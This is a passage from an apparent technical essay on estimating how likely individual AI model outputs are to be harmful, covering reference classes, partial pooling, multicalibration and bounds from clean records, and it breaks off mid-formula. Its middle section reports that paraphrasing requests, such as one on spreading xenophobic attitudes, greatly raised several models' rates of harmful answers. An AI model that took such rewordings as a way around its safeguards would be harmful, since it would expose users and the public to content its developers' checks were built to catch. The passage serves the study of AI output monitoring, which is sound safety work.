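Outputs from the same context are the most relevant, but there are rarely any. An agent's context includes the files it has read and the results of its earlier actions, so it almost never recurs exactly. A developer can create more outputs from the same context by running the model again, preferably on a simulated network. The new runs measure the query risk of the request rather than the risk of the run that already happened.

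Similar contexts are easier to find than identical ones, but the risk estimate then depends on how the developer measures similarity. A task category contains far more outputs, although it may group a hospital's own technician with a burglar.

Past outputs for a user or application can be evidence of intentions that a single request doesn't reveal. However, few users have enough outputs to measure the rate of a rare harm, and the record of a whole customer group mostly reflects what other people did. Using only outputs from the same model version avoids relying on an older version's rates, which may no longer apply, but those outputs cover every kind of task. The rate for all outputs is based on the most data, but it is the same for every output, so it can't show which ones are riskier.

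### The narrowest class with reliable data

Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available, which works well when a narrower class has a clear rate. Roth and Tolbert describe an incident at a Washington club where most of the attendants, but few of the members, were Black. A white woman mistook the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have seen that Franklin wasn't one. A developer makes a similar mistake by judging an output by the customer's group when the output itself contains better evidence.

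For rare harms, it is hard to decide what counts as reliable. If a class contains $k$ harmful outputs, the typical error in its estimated harm rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ of that rate, so 25 harmful outputs give an error of about 20%. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, finding 25 requires labeling about 250,000 outputs.

By this standard, the 100,000 hospital outputs are not a reliable class because only 2 of them were harmful. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful outputs runs from about 1 in 410,000 to 1 in 14,000 for this class, and from about 1 in 7,900 to 1 in 36 for the 200 similar contexts. Network scans and outputs from the same model version both meet the standard, but neither class contains the other, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

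Requiring a minimum number of harmful outputs before using a group's own rate also makes scores jump. Suppose a group's observed rate is 1 in 200, and the developer uses the overall rate of 1 in 10,000 until the group has 25 harmful outputs. At the 25th, the score of every output in the group becomes 50 times higher, even though one more label hardly changes the evidence.

Lowering the cutoff doesn't solve the problem either. The narrowest possible class contains only the new output, so we know only that its harm rate is either 0 or 1. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, notes that if such vague knowledge of a narrow class could override precise knowledge of a broad one, we could infer nothing useful from rates.

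### When two classes overlap and the overlap is empty

The rates for network scans and hospital outputs conflict, and the developer has no data on outputs that are both. According to Thorn, Reichenbach thought nothing could be inferred in such a case without data on the overlap. Thorn argues that the two known rates are often enough for a reasonable estimate.

His method is to draw one member from each class and keep the pair only if both members have the property in question or both lack it. If the rates in the two classes are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the share of the remaining pairs that have the property is

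$$r=\frac{r_1r_2}{r_1r_2+(1-r_1)(1-r_2)}.$$

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. If 60% of residents of south-facing apartments and 40% of third-floor residents own a car, the formula gives Robert a 50% chance of owning one.

That is a sensible answer for car ownership, but for rare harms the formula's estimates are far too low. It gives the hospital scan a risk of about 1 in 50 million, a thousand times lower than the rate for hospitals, the safer of the two classes. If an output belonged to two classes that each had a rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the overall rate, the formula would give it a risk of 1 in a million, which is a hundred times lower than the overall rate.

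This happens because the formula treats a rate of 50% as neutral. As Thorn himself shows, combining any class with one whose rate is 50% leaves the first class's rate unchanged. The neutral rate for harm should be the base rate, because membership of a class is evidence of harm only if the class's rate differs from that of the whole population. Bayes' rule corrects the formula by dividing by the overall odds:

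$$\text{odds}(\text{both classes})=\frac{\text{odds}(\text{class 1})\times\text{odds}(\text{class 2})}{\text{odds}(\text{all outputs})}.$$

The hospital scan now has a risk of about 1 in 5,000, between the rates of its two classes. An output in two classes that each have a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a risk of about 1 in 100. Alfred's odds of having paid are 9 to 1 as a Scout, 2 to 1 as a Canadian and 1 to 99 as an attendee. His combined odds of having paid are therefore 1,782 to 1, which agrees with the count.

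The corrected formula assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent, both among harmful outputs and among harmless ones. Hospitals might have a low rate only because they usually ask for harmless things, such as summaries of patient leaflets. Their record would then be weak evidence about network scans, and the estimate should be closer to 1 in 1,000. But if network scans are risky only because criminals request so many of them, a hospital's scan could be as safe as the hospital's other requests.

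The existing labels can't show which explanation is right. A developer can follow Reichenbach's advice and simulate hospitals asking for scans, but if the risk is 1 in 5,000, the developer would need about 15,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful output.

### Splitting until the rate stops changing

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, had a stricter standard for a good class. In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, he calls a class homogeneous if no set of properties divides it into parts with different rates. A class that can be divided this way isn't homogeneous, even if nobody knows of the division.

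The class of all network scans fails this standard if scans of a customer's own network are safer than scans of someone else's. The developer should then split the class by who owns the network and look for further splits within each part. But as Roth and Tolbert point out, finite data and computation are not enough to find a homogeneous class or to confirm that a class is homogeneous.

When harms are rare, it takes a lot of data to detect that one part of a class is riskier than another. Suppose a class has a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, and one half of it is twice as risky as the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test, a developer needs about 70 harmful outputs, which means labeling about 700,000 outputs. Those labels test only one way of splitting the class, and 20 yes-or-no features divide outputs into more than a million groups.

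Observed rates are also a poor guide to when to stop splitting a class of outputs, because nearly every split changes them. If a class of 10,000 outputs contains one harmful output, any division into halves gives one half a rate of 0 and the other a rate of 1 in 5,000. A developer who tries enough divisions will find some that look important by chance.

For finished outputs, the standard requires splitting the classes until each is almost entirely harmful or almost entirely harmless. The text of an output largely determines whether it is harmful, so another feature of the text nearly always separates harmful outputs from harmless ones. By the time the splitting ends, the developer has in effect read the outputs.

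Query risk comes closer to meeting Salmon's standard, because when a developer samples repeatedly from one model in exactly the same context, nothing in the context distinguishes the harmful outputs from the others.

A developer can use several classes of past outputs instead of finding one perfect class. One method is multicalibration, which requires scores to match the observed rates in many overlapping classes at once. Another is to combine the rates of a small class and a larger one.

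### Partial pooling

Estimates for small groups should also use data from larger groups, because a small group's raw harm rate depends mostly on luck. Suppose a developer sorts 200,000 outputs into 1,000 groups of 200, and the true harm rate in every group is 1 in 10,000. About 20 groups will contain a harmful output, giving them a raw rate of at least 1 in 200, and the other 980 or so will have a raw rate of 0. A developer who ranked outputs by these rates would put those 20 groups first, even though their outputs are no riskier than the rest.

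Partial pooling estimates a group's rate by combining its own data with that of a larger collection. In the beta-binomial model, each group $g$ has a true rate $\theta_g$ that comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. The number of harmful outputs $k_g$ among the group's $n_g$ labeled outputs then follows the same rule as repeated tosses of a biased coin:

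$$\theta_g\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(wm,\;w(1-m)\bigr),\qquad k_g\mid\theta_g\sim\text{Binomial}(n_g,\theta_g).$$

Here $m$ is the average rate across groups, and $w$ is the weight of this prior information. After seeing the group's labels, the developer's estimate is

$$\hat\theta_g=\frac{k_g+wm}{n_g+w}.$$

This is the rate the group would have if the developer added $w$ imaginary outputs to it, a fraction $m$ of them harmful. The table shows some results for $m$ = 1 in 10,000.

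| Labels in the group | Raw rate | Estimate if the prior counts as 10,000 outputs | Estimate if the prior counts as 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 harmful in 200 | 0 | 1 in 10,200 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1 harmful in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 1,090 |
| 100 harmful in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 297 | 1 in 210 |

In a group of 200 labeled outputs, finding the first harmful one doubles the estimate under the heavier prior and multiplies it by 11 under the lighter prior. The choice of prior matters much less once the group has 20,000 labels.

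The weight should depend on how much the true rates vary between groups. If $V$ is the variance of those rates, the beta distribution implies

$$w=\frac{m(1-m)}{V}-1.$$

If groups are nearly alike, $V$ is small and $w$ is large, so a small group's own data have little effect on its estimate. A weight of 10,000 means the standard deviation of the true rates is about equal to their average, and a weight of 1,000 means it is about three times the average. Observed rates vary more than true ones, so a developer who estimates $V$ from data first has to subtract the variance due to chance, which is about $m(1-m)/n$ for groups of $n$ outputs.

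For rare harms, most of the information about $w$ comes from groups with more than one harmful output. In 10,000 groups of 200 outputs each, a developer should expect about 2 such groups if all the true rates are equal, 4 if $w$ is 10,000 and 17 if $w$ is 1,000. The difference between 4 and 17 is large enough to distinguish the two values of $w$, but the developer needs two million labels to do so. With a tenth of the data, the expected number is below 2 in all three cases.

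Only an automated grader could label so many outputs, but its errors could distort the result. If it repeatedly flags the same kind of harmless output, as Anthropic's classifiers did with conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, some groups will seem to contain several harmful outputs. The groups will then appear to differ more than they do, and $w$ will be too small.

A developer who uses pooling still faces the reference class problem, because they have to choose the larger collection. The 200 similar contexts in the example are all network scans, so the developer could pool them with other scans, which have a rate of 1 in 1,000, or with all outputs. If the prior is worth 10,000 outputs, the estimate is 1 in 930 with other scans and 1 in 5,100 with all outputs. The choice matters less when the prior is worth fewer outputs. With a prior worth 1,000 outputs, the estimates are 1 in 600 with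 other scans and 1 in 1,090 with all outputs.

With the heavier prior, a developer can also miss a dangerous group. If the true rate among the 200 similar contexts is 1 in 200, the estimate of 1 in 5,100 is about 25 times too low. A developer who sees one harmful output in a small group would therefore benefit from labeling more outputs from it, even if the pooled estimate is still low.

Hospital scans have no labels yet, so their pooled estimate is the prior average. The developer could calculate that average with the corrected odds formula, start at 1 in 5,000, and update the estimate as labels arrive.

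### Same meaning, different risk

Past outputs from similar contexts are useful for comparison only if similar requests have similar risks. Angell and colleagues tested this for small changes in wording in the paraphrase experiment that included the earlier Phi-4 example. The language model Grok-3 rewrote the requests but refused to rephrase four about biological threats, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites.

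The researchers estimated the query risk of every version with a method that needs far fewer samples than direct counting. Rewording also shifted the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude for other requests and models. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated query risk was about 1 in 8 million on the original wording and 28% on a rewrite that asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45% when the request asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread".

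Each of these examples compares the original with the most harmful of its 25 rewrites, which exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. Suppose the query risks of different wordings vary at random, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of 10), and the original wording is no safer than the others. The riskiest of 25 rewrites would still typically be about 90 times as risky as the original, and the safest, which the examples leave out, would be about 1/90 as risky.

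Selection alone would produce gaps as large as those in the examples only if wording had an enormous effect. Llama-3.1-8B's risk on the xenophobia request rose by a factor of about 2 million. For selection alone to explain that rise, the standard deviation would have to be about three orders of magnitude, under the same assumptions. However, some of the smallest estimates may be far from the truth, since nobody can check a risk of a few in a trillion by direct sampling.

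Angell and colleagues also checked whether the worst rewrites only seemed riskier because their estimates were too high. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 new outputs for the original and 100 for its worst rewrite. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful output for 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites. The shares were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The worst rewrites were therefore riskier than the originals, but this test doesn't measure the risk of an average rewrite.

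Some rewrites also changed the meaning. One original was about how to beat up a neighbor without getting caught or leaving fingerprints, while the rewrite was about how to "physically confront" the neighbor and "avoid detection". A model might be more willing to answer the rewrite because the request is actually milder. Other pairs, including the ones about xenophobia, are much closer in meaning.

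Similarity of meaning is therefore a weak basis for estimating the risk of one exact wording. Suppose 25 wordings of a request each have a query risk of 1 in a million, and a 26th has a query risk of 20%. The average across all 26 is about 0.8%, which is nearly 7,700 times too high for each of the safe wordings and 26 times too low for the dangerous one.

The average is still a reason for the developer to investigate the topic. If future users choose among the wordings at random, 0.8% of their requests will get a harmful answer.

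Angell and colleagues found that group estimates of this kind hold for new wordings. They used 30% of the rewrites to accurately predict how likely the other 70% were to include a request whose query risk exceeded a given threshold. They apparently divided individual rewrites at random. If so, nearly every request in the 70% had a paraphrase in the 30%, and the result supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests more than predictions about new topics.

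Grouping contexts by the model's behavior might work better than grouping them by meaning. For instance, a developer with access to the model's probabilities could group contexts by how likely the model is to begin its reply with a refusal. The paraphrase experiment doesn't test this. It also measures only query risk, so it doesn't show how well any grouping ranks existing outputs.

### How many similar cases support an estimate

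Doctors face the same problem when they use a statistical model to predict one patient's outcome. Even if the model was trained on thousands of people, very few of them may resemble that patient. For this reason, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend reporting the uncertainty of each prediction. One tool they discuss gives a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. They note that predictions are less certain for people with rare combinations of characteristics. The hospital scan is a similar case, because scans and hospitals are both common in the data but the combination is new.

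Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert this uncertainty into a number of similar patients. If the predicted risk is $\hat p$, the number is

$$N^*=\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\text{Var}(\hat p)},$$

where $\text{Var}(\hat p)$ is how much the prediction would vary if the researchers had trained the model on other samples of the same size. The formula gives the number of patients like this one whose average outcome would be equally precise. (The name "effective sample size" also has a different meaning, for data in which observations depend on one another.) To estimate the variance, the researchers generate new outcomes from the fitted model, train it again on each simulated dataset, and compare the resulting predictions for the same patient. They did this 200 times for each model.

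They tried the method on 23,034 American heart attack patients, using five kinds of model to predict death within 30 days. When they tested the models on 17,796 patients from other countries, all five ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.82 or 0.83. However, the number of similar patients behind a typical prediction differed greatly between the models.

| Model | Median number of similar patients | Smallest number |
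|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (a logistic regression that shrinks its weights) | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 4 | 1 |

Half of the random forest's predictions were no more precise than an average over four patients, even though the model was trained on more than 23,000. The five models also often estimated substantially different risks for the same patient. A developer who compared classifiers of AI outputs only by AUROC would miss both problems.

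A large $N^*$ can be misleading too, because the measure assumes that the model is correct. For some patients with extremely low predicted risks, the logistic regression's $N^*$ was larger than the number of patients in the data, reaching 63,125 in one case. It can be this high because the regression assumes that the same formula applies to everyone. Most AI outputs also have extremely low predicted risks, so a developer could easily see values like these and trust them too much.

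For rare harms, multiplying $N^*$ by the predicted risk is useful because it gives the expected number of harmful cases among the similar ones. At the average death rate of 7%, 2,532 similar patients would include about 177 deaths. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the same number of similar outputs would include only about 0.25 harmful outputs on average.

The uncertainty matters most when an estimate is close to a decision threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the uncertainty falls on each side of the threshold, and that a split such as 60% to 40% might justify gathering more information. In the earlier example, delaying an output makes sense if its probability of harm exceeds 1 in 5,000. A group with one harmful output in 200 has a pooled estimate of 1 in 5,100 if the prior counts as 10,000 outputs, so the developer would release the group's outputs without delay. But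 the group's true rate has a 40% chance of being above the threshold. If the prior counts as 1,000 outputs, that chance is 82% and the estimate is 1 in 1,090, which is high enough to justify a delay.

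## Whether a single output has a risk of its own

The pooled estimate for the 200 contexts similar to the hospital scan was 1 in 930 or 1 in 5,100, depending on which larger collection was used. Either figure could be the real risk only if a single output has a risk of its own, apart from the rates of the groups it belongs to.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) divides accounts of probability into those that start from groups and those that start from individuals. In a group account, a risk of 1% means that 1% of the cases in some collection are harmful. Probability in an individual account might be a physical tendency of the single case, or a person's degree of belief, measured by the odds they would accept.

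People often treat a figure for a group as the risk of one person in it. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid suggests that the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of up to 87% by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

### From the group to the individual

A group's rate can serve as the probability for a single case if the cases are repeated trials under identical conditions, like tosses of one coin. A weaker condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information about their outcomes. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of cases to be exchangeable must expect the share of harmful cases to settle at some value. If they learned that value, they should use it as the probability for each case.

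Exchangeability depends on what the assessor knows. Dawid's example is a group of students who differ in ability. An examiner who can't tell the strong students from the weak ones can use the overall failure rate for each of them. If the examiner then learns that one student is bright, the overall rate no longer applies to that student. Similarly, a developer who learns that an output is a flagged network scan can no longer use the overall rate for that output.

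Dawid then asks how likely a student called Karl is to fail statistics. The answer could be Karl's failure rate in other subjects, or other students' failure rate in statistics. These rates usually differ, just as the rates for a user and a task do. Karl's failure rate over unlimited attempts at the statistics exam looks more like a risk of his own, because information about other students or subjects wouldn't change it.

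But each failure might hurt Karl's confidence and make the next failure more likely. Dawid compares this with an urn that contains one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. The share of red draws eventually settles at a value that depends largely on chance in the early draws, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The long-run share is therefore a poor description of the first draw, which had a 50% chance of being red.

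### Running the same context again

It is much easier to repeat a trial with a language model than with Karl. A developer can start every run with the same model, context and sampling settings, and can erase all traces of the previous run. The query risk is then a physical property of the system, much like the bias of a coin, and the developer can measure it by counting. If it is 1%, 10,000 runs will typically measure it to within about a tenth of its value. An agent that keeps notes between runs, or that works on a live website, would have the same problem as Karl.

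One objection is that an output's probability of being harmful is already 0 or 1 before the model starts writing. Computers usually choose tokens with pseudorandom numbers, so anyone who knew the seed, the number that starts the sequence, could in principle predict the output. Dawid considers a similar objection about coins, whose tosses might be predictable from the exact motion of every molecule involved. He is inclined to think that nobody who asks about a coin's chances means to include such detailed information. The same reply seems right here, because a developer who asks how dangerous a context is wants to know what happens across many seeds.

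Query risk is thus a matter of fact once the developer has fixed the context, the settings and the definition of harm. The developer can rerun the context to find out whether its query risk is 0.0001 or 0.1. Weather forecasters lack this advantage because they can't rerun a day. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that records of rain can't distinguish a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began.

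### What the probability of a finished output describes

Running the model again can't establish the risk of an output that already exists. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) note in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that the "probability" that a fixed answer is correct may be either 0 or 1.

People often assign probabilities to facts that are already fixed but unknown. After American troops killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama said that the evidence that bin Laden was in the compound had been "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden had been either there or somewhere else, so the 55% described the evidence. The risk of a single output is likewise a probability that describes the evidence.

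Two different risk estimates for one output can therefore both be right. In the riskier group of the earlier example, the chance of harm is 0.1% before the detector runs. Afterwards, it is 8.3% if the detector flags the output and about 0.01% if it doesn't. These later risks average 0.1% over all the group's outputs. Dawid shows that valid forecasts based on less information are, in the long run, averages of valid forecasts based on more. A developer who has the detector's result should use it, but a developer who gave 0.1% without it made no mistake.

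Output risk isn't arbitrary, though, because a developer can test many such probabilities against what happened. Dawid works from individuals to groups in this way. He starts with a forecaster who gives a probability for each case, and requires the average forecast to match the share of cases in which the event occurs. A forecaster who says 50% every day passes this test in a place where it rains every other day. Checking only the odd-numbered days would show the problem, since it rains on all of them or none. The strictest version of the test requires a match in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information.

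Two forecasters who use the same information and pass all of these tests must eventually agree, so the information determines the probabilities in the long run. But this result applies to infinite sequences, so a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass. Also, no method can guarantee passing for every possible sequence of outcomes. Dawid concludes that forecasters shouldn't be judged by how close they come to the "objective" individual risks, because "there are no such things". His view fits finished outputs well but fits query risk less well, because repeating the query can reveal how far an estimate was from the true value.

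### Why two good scores can't disagree often

If the data don't determine a single output's risk, two developers might build scores that fit past outputs equally well but give new outputs very different risks. The models of heart attack deaths came close to this: they ranked patients about equally well but often differed on the same patient. Roth and Tolbert accept that the data can't settle every case, but they argue that if two scores differ substantially on many cases, the data will show that at least one of them is wrong.

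Their argument starts with consistency. A score $f$ is consistent with a reference class $S$ if its average prediction there is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the observed rate:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid x\in S]-\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful}\mid x\in S)\,\bigr|\le\epsilon.$$

If true individual probabilities exist, they would be consistent with every class. A score that is inconsistent with even one class therefore can't consist of true probabilities.

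Multicalibration requires consistency with many overlapping classes at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness. A bank could predict that every member of a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Those predictions would be right on average but would hurt members who were well able to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if the bank can identify those members from its data and there are enough of them. Within each class, the standard definition also requires consistency for each set of outputs with the same score.

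Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated score always exists and gave a procedure for finding one. The procedure looks for a class where the average prediction is wrong and shifts the predictions in that class by the size of the error. If the class contains a share $\mu$ of all outputs and the error is $\Delta$, the score's mean squared error falls by $\mu\Delta^2$. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end.

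Very small classes are out of reach. A simple bound on the number of labels grows with the sixth power of $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the share of the population in the smallest class, so halving that share multiplies the bound by 64. (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove a better bound.)

Multicalibrated scores can still disagree, and Roth and Tolbert use the disagreement to define a new class. They take all the outputs on which two scores differ by more than $\epsilon$ and divide them according to which score is higher. If the scores differ this much on at least a share $\epsilon$ of outputs, one of the two parts must contain at least $\epsilon/2$ of all outputs. In that part, the scores' average predictions are more than $\epsilon$ apart, so at least one of them differs from the observed rate by more than $\epsilon/2$.

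For example, suppose that across a fifth of all outputs, score A predicts an average risk of 30% and score B predicts 10%. If 12% of these outputs are harmful, A's average is 18 percentage points too high. Lowering A's predictions for these outputs by 18 points reduces its mean squared error over all outputs by $0.2\times0.18^2$, or about 0.0065.

The procedure that Roth and colleagues call Reconcile repeats this correction until the scores differ by more than $\epsilon$ on less than a share $\epsilon$ of outputs. The number of labels it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the scores are or how many features they use. With an initial squared error of at most $E$ and a chance $\delta$ of failure, Roth and Tolbert's formula is

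$$n\approx\frac{\sqrt{E}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{3.5}}.$$

In their example, the initial squared error is 0.1 and the two scores must agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The formula gives about 34,000 labeled samples and 800 rounds of correction.

The figure of 34,000 leaves out constant factors, which may be large. Roth and colleagues had proved an earlier version of the result with the constants included. With every setting at 0.05, that version needs roughly a billion samples to guarantee that the two scores differ by more than 0.05 in fewer than 10% of cases. This bound covers the worst possible pair of scores, and a typical pair would probably need far fewer samples.

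Roth and colleagues also stress that their procedure guarantees that the two scores will agree, but not that they will be accurate. Each correction makes a score more accurate, but the corrections stop once the scores agree, even if both are still far from the truth.

### Multicalibrated scores for language models

Developers have reason to check a language model's scores group by group. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models such as LLaMA3 have well-calibrated confidence only in English. A calibrated average could hide the errors in other languages. A single correction may be enough when the bias is the same in every group. The three models in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) all overestimated how likely their code was to be secure.

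Detommaso and colleagues tested multicalibration on single answers to questions, using four small models and six question sets. They asked a model whether each answer was correct and used its probability of replying "True" as the score. They then formed groups by clustering the questions or by asking a model yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether they involved mathematics.

On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the best multicalibration method tested reduced the squared error from 0.305 to 0.225. Rescaling all the scores with one formula, without groups, reduced it to 0.228, so the groups added little. A version of the original multicalibration algorithm reduced it only to 0.252, because it fitted chance patterns in small groups.

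The results on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, show that calibrated scores can still rank answers poorly. Four of the five methods, with and without groups, had an accuracy of 77.8% and a squared error of about 0.173. Giving every answer the same probability would produce almost exactly these numbers if 77.8% of the answers had the same label. The calibrated scores therefore seem to have barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

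*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) looks for better groups by adding to a given set and drawing on the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Wrong answers are common in tests like those of Detommaso and colleagues, so good results there don't show that the method works for harms that occur once in 10,000 outputs.

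### When harms are rare

Roth and Tolbert's tolerance of 0.05 barely constrains scores for rare harms. In the example with 100 harmful outputs in a million, any class of at least 2,000 outputs has a harm rate of at most 5%, even if it contains all 100 harmful ones. A score that gives every output a risk of zero is therefore consistent with every such class.

Reconcile wouldn't correct the zero score either. If the other score combines the detector's flags with the group rates, it differs from zero by more than 0.05 only on the 990 flagged outputs in the riskier group, which are 0.1% of the total. The procedure allows disagreement on up to 5% of outputs, so it would stop immediately and leave both scores unchanged. But reviewers who used the other score to choose those 990 outputs would find about 82 of the 100 harmful ones, while the zero score wouldn't show them which outputs to read first.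 The two scores have similar squared errors, 0.0001 for the zero score and 0.000093 for the other.

A smaller tolerance requires far more samples. With 0.0001 for both the tolerance and the initial squared error, and the same 95% confidence, the formula gives about 3 trillion samples, again without constants. At 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would take more than three years to produce that many outputs, and someone would have to label them all. The zero score would still be consistent with the population as a whole, because its error there is exactly 0.0001, equal to the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth of the base rate would require about 3,000 times as many samples.

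The earlier version of the theorem has separate limits for how much the scores may differ and for the share of outputs on which they may differ by more than that, but this doesn't help much. If the scores may differ by more than 0.0001 on 5% of outputs, it still requires about 2.4 trillion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In a million outputs, that 5% is 50,000, which could include every harmful one.

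These numbers are for a guarantee that covers any two scores. Choosing between two specific scores can take far fewer labels, because the developer can find the outputs on which they disagree without any labels, and then label only those. Suppose one score gives a large group of outputs a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the other gives it 3 in 10,000. Among 100,000 labeled outputs from the group, the developer should expect about 10 harmful ones if the lower estimate is right and 30 if the higher one is, a difference that is usually large enough to show which is right. But the labels have to be accurate. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs would add about 1,000 false cases, so people would have to check its flags.

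Another option is to apply the argument only to outputs already known to be risky. Among flagged outputs in the riskier group, 8.3% are harmful, so the zero score fails even with a tolerance of 0.05. If the starting score is 8.3% for all of them, the formula requires about 30,000 labels. The developer would need about 30 million outputs to collect that many flagged ones. This approach also leaves out the 18 harmful outputs per million that fall outside the subset.

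A developer could also measure disagreement as a ratio, for example by looking for outputs whose risk is more than twice as high under one score as under the other. Much of Roth and Tolbert's argument still works. If one score's average prediction in a class is more than twice the other's, the observed rate can't be within a factor of 1.4 of both. The developer still needs enough harmful outputs in the class to measure its rate. The proof that the corrections end soon would also have to change, because correcting a tiny risk barely reduces squared error. A measure based on logarithms might work better, since it penalizes large proportional errors even when the risks are small.

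Roth and colleagues imagine two models that still disagree about 1% of people, including a man called Kasey. They argue that such cases are few enough for experts to examine individually, or for the decision-maker to use whichever prediction favors the person. But 1% of a million outputs is 10,000, ten times as many as the reviewers can read.

For harmful outputs, the cautious equivalent of favoring Kasey is to use the higher of the two scores. When the zero score and the useful score disagree, this rule puts the 990 flagged outputs from the riskier group at the top of the queue, and the reviewers have time to read them all. The rule works less well if one score exaggerates the risk of many harmless outputs, because those would then fill the queue.

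## Harms too rare to appear in the record

Most groups of past outputs contain no harmful ones. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, a typical group of 200 has a 98% chance of containing none. Its raw harm rate is then zero, but its outputs still carry some risk. A developer therefore needs to know how large that risk could be and whether it can be measured before the harm happens.

### What a clean record rules out

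Suppose a group has a true harm rate of $p$ and its $n$ labeled outputs are independent. The chance that none of them is harmful is $(1-p)^n$. A higher rate makes a clean record less likely, so the developer can look for the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model produces $n$ outputs and none is harmful, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is about $3/n$. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

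A thousand clean outputs rule out only rates above about 1 in 333, which is 30 times the base rate of 1 in 10,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean outputs. Even a million clean outputs are compatible with a rate of 3 in a million, which would mean 7,500 harmful replies a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release because people use these models so much.

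The bound also depends on the grader. If a grader catches a share $s$ of harmful outputs, a clean record limits the rate of harms it can catch to below $3/n$, and the rate of all harms to below $3/(sn)$. The graders that Hu and colleagues tested caught 30 to 52% of harms, which would raise the bound to between $6/n$ and $10/n$. The bound is weaker still if the outputs depend on one another.

The rule of three gives an upper limit. For a single best estimate, the classic answer is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any data. After $k$ harmful outputs in $n$, the average of the remaining possibilities is

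$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

With no harmful outputs this is $1/(n+2)$, about a third of the upper bound.

| Clean outputs | 95% upper bound (rule of three) | Estimate (Laplace's rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 202 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,002 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 1,000,002 |

Laplace's rule is a case of partial pooling in which the prior counts as two outputs, one of them harmful. That is a very pessimistic prior for rare harms. Suppose a developer has a million clean outputs. If the developer applies the rule to them as one group, the expected number of harmful outputs in the next million is one. If the developer divides them into 5,000 groups of 200 and applies the rule to each, the expected number rises to about 4,950, although the evidence hasn't changed.

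After 10,000 sunrises, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the sun won't rise tomorrow. Laplace himself noted that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident. Similarly, a developer who knows the harm rates of other groups should use a prior based on them. With the earlier prior, worth 10,000 outputs, a group of 200 outputs with no recorded harm has an estimated risk of 1 in 10,200, instead of the 1 in 202 given by Laplace's rule.

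For groups with clean records, both rules depend only on the number of outputs, so they rank the smallest groups first. That order might help a developer decide where to collect more labels, but it contains no information about which groups are dangerous.

### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

A developer can run the model repeatedly on a single context without waiting for more traffic. But by the rule of three, showing that the risk of harm in that context is below 1 in a million takes 3 million runs without a harmful output.

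Importance sampling can reduce that number. The developer draws answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and then corrects for the alteration by weighting each answer. If $p(x\mid c)$ is the probability that the original model gives output $x$ in context $c$, and $q(x\mid c)$ is the same probability for the altered model, the query risk is

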